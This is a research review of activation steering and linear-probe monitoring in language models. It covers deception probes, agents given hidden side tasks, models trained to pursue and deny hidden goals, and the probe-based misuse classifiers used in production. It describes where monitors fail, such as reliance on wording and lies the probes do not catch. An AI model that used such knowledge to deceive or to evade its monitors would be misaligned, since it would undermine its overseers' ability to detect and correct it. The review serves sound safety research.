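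To find out how common such vectors are, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that 86–94% of activation space barely affects the output. They ran 200 prompts through each model and counted the dimensions along which activations hardly varied, which doesn't measure how sensitive the output is to those dimensions. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions would count as unimportant even if the output depended on all of them. The reported 94% for Llama is below this minimum, and the counts in the same table would give about 99%. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the dimensions with little variation are the ones that don't affect the output.

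Their steering experiments are better evidence. They steered Llama and Qwen 2.5 3B on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and scored the text with classifiers. Adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector changed the average scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible. They also compared each difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the same activations. The two vectors in each pair had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The effects could also be similar because neither vector did much, and *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that directions of maximum variance did not work for steering personality.

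Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector still changed the model's outputs. It changed the next-token scores by 54–105% as much as steering had, whereas a vector in a part of activation space that doesn't affect the output would have produced a change close to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores more. But a replacement removes the old vector and adds a new one, so it moves the activation √2 times as far. Even if every direction mattered equally, adding the perpendicular vector would change the scores only about 0.71 times as much as the replacement. In Qwen, the ratio was 0.67–0.73.

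These results therefore support the weaker claim that many vectors change a trait about equally but affect the rest of the output differently. Even this weaker claim gives reason to doubt that a vector that successfully changes a trait matches the model's own representation of it. Earlier examples support the same doubt, such as the refusal vectors that had low cosine similarity but acted through nearly the same circuit.

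### The best direction for reading is often not the best for steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between a probe and a difference in means. If d is the difference in means and Σ describes how activations vary within each class, the directions are proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹d,

where I is the identity matrix. As in ridge regression, a small λ allows large weights on entries with little variation. A very large λ gives the difference in means.

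For example, suppose the difference in means is (2, 1) and the two entries have variances of 4 and 0.1 within each class. With λ = 0, the probe is (2/4, 1/0.1) = (0.5, 10). It relies almost entirely on the second entry, where the classes overlap less. But its cosine similarity with (2, 1) is only 0.49, so a push of length one along the probe moves activations 0.49 units along the difference in means.

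Steering at a higher strength generally has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. In all six combinations, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means.

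For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and directions between the two had an effect 27–56% larger. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. They measured changes in the probabilities of answers or words, which may not change what the model writes.

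Pan and colleagues also found that their probes for the four values were nearly perpendicular to the corresponding differences in means, with cosine similarities of 0.01–0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the probe directions as causally inert, but in the 3B model, steering along them increased emphasis on the intended value in 55.5% of comparisons, about the same as the 55.2% for uncorrected differences in means. The direction from a good probe may therefore work well or badly for steering.

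### What a successful steering vector changes

Steering may raise the intended score for the wrong reason. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They computed steering vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer.

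A vector that represented the meaning "expected" should favour whichever letter now stood for it. In most cases, the vectors kept favouring the original letter. Across four models, the effect on the original letters was 4.63 before the change and 3.00–4.13 afterwards, measured as a difference in log-probability. The effect on the original meanings fell to between −0.97 and 2.18.

Gao and colleagues identified a subspace of at most 16 dimensions to which the models' choice of answer letter was most sensitive. The part of the steering vectors in this subspace made up 15.4% of their squared length but kept 96.3% of their effect on the letters. When the researchers computed the vectors from activations before the answer options appeared, this effect almost vanished. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, however, the vectors' effect depended more on the answers' meaning than on their letters.

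A steering vector's effect on multiple-choice answers can also differ from its effect on what a model writes. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for refusal and sycophancy on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly affected multiple-choice answers but did not increase refusals in open-ended responses. The sycophancy vector clearly increased sycophancy, but only in open-ended responses.

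### Testing a single-direction intervention

A developer relying on one direction should choose it and its strength on one set of prompts and test it on another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* came close to this by choosing each strength on half of its questions and testing on the other half, although 12–15% of the test questions had also helped to set the strengths in other splits. The test prompts should cover different forms of the behaviour, because steering can work on average and still fail on one of them. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer, the share of errors that became "I don't know" rose by 18–44 percentage points for uncertain errors, but by only 2–5 points for errors that the models repeated consistently.

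Steering vectors need to be tested at several strengths because a single one may be too weak to work or strong enough to break the model. The effect should grow with strength while the text stays coherent. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, one role vector made Qwen 3 32B repeat the same phrase over and over at the highest strength, which would make a low sycophancy score meaningless. Random vectors of the same length are a useful control. In the same model, they also reduced sycophancy on average, and the three most successful roles had effects only 1.0–1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average.

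The developer should also test both adding and removing the direction, because the refusal experiments showed that adding is the easier test to pass. If adding works but removing doesn't, the direction may still be useful for causing the behaviour, but the developer shouldn't count on removing the direction to prevent it.

Developers who steer one behaviour should also test the behaviours most closely related to it. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering refusal affected nearly every other safety-related measure but changed reasoning scores by less than 2%, so testing only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing sycophancy can make a model less able to change its answer when a user gives it a good reason, so this is one ability to test when steering against sycophancy.

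If one direction fails some of these tests, adding a second may help. To compare the one-direction and two-direction interventions fairly, the developer should give each the same number of tuning attempts and the same limit on how much it may disturb the model on unrelated text.

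## What the number of dimensions means for monitoring

If some kind of misuse or deception shifts activations by a distance L at an angle θ to a linear probe's direction, the probe's score rises by L cos θ. A shift at 60° therefore raises the score by only half of L, and a perpendicular shift doesn't change it. Beyond 90° the score falls, so the cases the probe should catch are scored as safer than harmless ones.

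Suppose scores on harmless cases follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags any case that scores above 2.33. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is then 1%. The table shows what happens when a kind of misuse shifts activations by 3 standard deviations.

| Angle to the probe | Change in score | AUROC | Share caught |
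|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 60° | +1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 120° | −1.5 | 0.14 | under 0.01% |

At 60° the AUROC still looks respectable, but the monitor misses four cases in five.

This example assumes that harmless activations vary equally in every direction, but real activations don't, so angles can mislead. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If activations varied equally in every direction, the probes would have kept 82–86% of the separation between the two classes in the reasoning models. They kept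 88–98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores. A large angle is a good reason to test a monitor on labelled cases, but it doesn't show how many cases the monitor will miss.

### Many causes, one shared component

If four kinds of misuse shift activations equally far in four perpendicular directions, a single probe that weights them equally lies at 60° to each and picks up each shift at half strength. With n kinds, the strength is 1/√n, which is a quarter for 16 kinds.

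A single probe may still work for all the kinds if they share a component. Suppose each kind moves activations one unit along a common direction and three units along a direction of its own. Any two kinds then have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but a probe along the common direction registers one unit for every kind, however many there are. Whether one unit is enough depends on how much harmless cases vary along that direction. The jointly trained truth probe of Ying and colleagues may rely on a shared component like this, and the harmfulness signal at the end of a request may be another.

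A developer can also try to make different attacks look more alike before the probe reads them. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction after the user's message that told the model to classify the input. They read the activation at the end of that instruction, and the model then wrote its reply without that instruction. They used 13 public datasets of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat, and left each one out of training in turn.

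Asking the models for a label of "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5 9B. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well in Llama and Gemma. David and Fomin suggest that classifying aligns the scattered directions for different attack sources. In a separate analysis, the instruction raised Gemma's AUROC on an unseen source from 0.74 to 0.93. But Llama already scored 0.93 there without the instruction, and it had the largest gain in the main test, so alignment can't be the whole explanation.

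### Four designs for a monitor

The simplest way to widen coverage is to train one probe on varied data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games and conversations in which an assistant misreports what a tool returned. In half of the transcripts, the model's last response contradicts the conversation or a well-known fact. They tested probes trained on this data on AI agents that had a harmless task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden second task. After each action, they asked the agent a question, such as whether it had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

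In the three largest models, detection kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. The smaller sets also drew equally from all 28 sources, so the improvement came from more examples rather than more kinds of example. Training set size may be one reason these probes transferred well while the ones Moustafa and colleagues trained on 1,000 mixed examples did not.

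Another option is to use a specialised probe for each kind of case. For deception, Natarajan and colleagues found that matching probes to datasets gave a larger gain than using the best single probe, but they needed labelled examples from each dataset to find the match.

The remaining two designs confine the probe to a chosen subspace or let it combine features non-linearly. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026), Moustafa and colleagues compared both with an ordinary probe. Their two-direction probe first projects activations onto a plane spanned by a truth direction and a polarity direction. Their quadratic probe calculates

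w·x + xᵀWx + b,

where the matrix W gives weights to products of pairs of entries. The table shows AUROCs two thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The last column is for linear probes trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half.

| Kind of lie | One direction | Two directions | Quadratic | Trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be something it isn't | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
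| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The first three designs average 0.46, 0.47 and 0.39, all slightly worse than guessing. At an earlier layer they average 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45. On denials of dangerous knowledge in Gemma 2 27B, the ordinary probe's AUROC was 0.35, worse than guessing, and the quadratic probe's was 0.54, little better than guessing.

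The last column shows that one direction can detect each kind of lie well, so the other probes did not fail because they had too few dimensions. That column comes from activations recorded after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", while the other three come from the response itself. The question alone doesn't explain the difference, because a probe that also used the question but was trained on the general training data averaged only 0.35 at this layer.

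Projecting onto a plane only limits which single direction a linear classifier can learn, as did the components that Yoo and Skapars selected. This limit helps if the plane excludes misleading features, but there is no particular reason to expect a plane chosen to handle negation to exclude the features that accompany dangerous knowledge.

If one kind of misuse raises a component of a model's activations and another lowers it, a linear probe, which uses a single direction, catches at most one of them, while a non-linear probe that squares the component can catch both. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe and add products of two or more activation entries only when its result is uncertain. They report up to 10% better accuracy than a linear probe for particular categories of harmful request in some models. Their training and test prompts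 came from the same collection, so this advantage may not carry over to new kinds of input.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probe designs and found that their AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another in most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, where linear probes at the last token reached 0.89, small neural networks at the same token reached 0.94, and two designs that combined many tokens and layers reached 0.98. The choice of tokens and layers can therefore matter about as much as whether the probe is linear.

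### How false alarms add up

Several specialised probes cover more kinds of misuse, but each also raises false alarms of its own. If 16 independent probes each flag 1% of harmless cases, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 14.9%.

To hold the total to 1%, each probe may flag only 1 − 0.99^(1/16), or about 0.063%.

In the earlier example, this stricter limit raises each probe's threshold from 2.33 to 3.23 standard deviations. A probe that points exactly along a shift of 3 standard deviations then catches 41% of cases instead of 75%. A single probe placed between 16 perpendicular kinds of misuse would catch only about 6%. But a single probe catches more than the matching specialised one if it lies within about 46° of the shift. Specialised probes are therefore better only when the kinds of misuse have little in common.

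Correlation between the probes lowers the total. With 16 probes that each flag 1% of harmless cases, and normally distributed scores, the combined false-alarm rates are:

| Correlation between any two probes | Combined false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.9% |
| 0.5 | about 9% |
| 0.9 | about 3.3% |
| 1 | 1% |

Sixteen probes that each flag 1% of harmless cases would together flag 16% of them if no two probes flagged the same case. Limiting each probe to a false alarm rate of 1%/16, or 0.0625%, keeps the total at or below 1% however much the false alarms overlap. Developers can relax this limit if they find that false alarms overlap. They need to measure the overlap on harmless cases, because probes that flag the same clear-cut deception can still raise different false alarms.

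Correlated probes also tend to catch the same cases, so a high correlation reduces the benefits of using several probes as well as the drawbacks. Running several of Natarajan and colleagues' most closely correlated deception probes together would therefore probably add little coverage over running one.

### Probes in real use

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the experiments that informed this deployment. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on several other kinds of input, including prompts padded with code to nearly a million tokens. The table shows the share of attacks that four detectors missed and the share of long harmless prompts they flagged.

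| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

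The averaging probe missed almost every long attack because the rest of the prompt diluted the signal. If 500 harmful tokens each score 10 points higher than the rest, they raise the average by 5 points in a 1,000-token prompt but by less than 0.01 in a 900,000-token prompt. The second detector also scores each token along one direction, but keeps the highest value of a moving average. It caught nearly all the long attacks, so the averaging probe's failure was not due to harmfulness having too many dimensions. But it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

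The researchers selected the third detector for further experiments. It passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. No detector was best on every kind of input. A similar attention probe trained directly on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much. When the selected probe decided the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the other 8%, the overall error was lower than with either alone, although the uncertainty was large.

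Anthropic also uses a probe to decide which conversations need closer inspection. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a linear probe that combines activations from all of a model's layers into one score for harmful content related to weapons. If the score is high, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the final decision depends on both the probe and this second model. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

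A second stage makes it more practical to use several probes, because a false alarm at the first stage leads to some extra computation instead of a refusal. Five independent probes that each flag 1% of harmless cases would together flag 4.9%, slightly less than the share Anthropic's single probe passes to its second stage.

Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in input affected both their probe and an earlier text classifier. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. The earlier classifier, whose threshold they had set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public dataset, refused only 0.038% of real traffic. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced that Anthropic had introduced further probes for cyberattacks alongside Claude Opus 4.6, but they gave no figures for how well the probes detect attacks or how changes in input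 affect them.

Tsatsos found much larger problems with thresholds. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the training collection caught only 19–34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, because the probes gave those prompts lower scores. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. A developer who measures false alarms only on ordinary traffic would miss this higher rate.

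One explanation is that probes partly detect wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. In one comparison, controlling for these patterns lowered the probes' accuracy by 63 to 81 percentage points. Tsatsos's probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher in AUROC than a text-only classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but as little as 0.03 higher on the other benchmark.

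### What probes add to reading the text

A probe is more useful if it catches cases that a monitor reading the text would miss. Apollo Research found that its best deception probes performed about as well as GPT-4o reading the transcript, although the researchers had spent more effort refining the probes. In the published version, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary chat. The probes also often flagged honest confessions of earlier deception.

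Two monitors of equal quality can complement each other if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a text classifier were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a small text classifier also caught more harmful exchanges than combining two text classifiers. They measured the correlations on attempted jailbreaks, so the results don't measure how much the monitors' false alarms overlap on harmless traffic.

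In the hidden-task tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best AUROCs were close, at 98.7% for a probe and 97.7% for a text monitor. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden-task steps than a Kimi K3 monitor did. Part of this advantage may come from the agent's reasoning and system prompt, which its activations can reflect but the text monitors weren't given. The researchers also set each detector's threshold on the test data, which isn't possible in real monitoring.

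They describe earlier comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed. They report that Parrack and colleagues (2025) found probes at least as effective as text monitors on many tasks, but that access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent that audits other models.

The case for probes is clearest when a model's text can't show whether it is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, although only one had been trained to pursue it. A probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. Across eight models with hidden goals, however, the probe's median AUROC was 90.8%, while a score based on how likely the model was to admit lying reached 91.3%. That score requires the model's output probabilities but no trained probe.

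A probe also depends on the model representing its statement as false while making it. One model was trained to promote a fictional company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. The probe detected these denials almost perfectly when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the model gave similar denials, but the probe caught only 2% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in the role it takes on with free customers.
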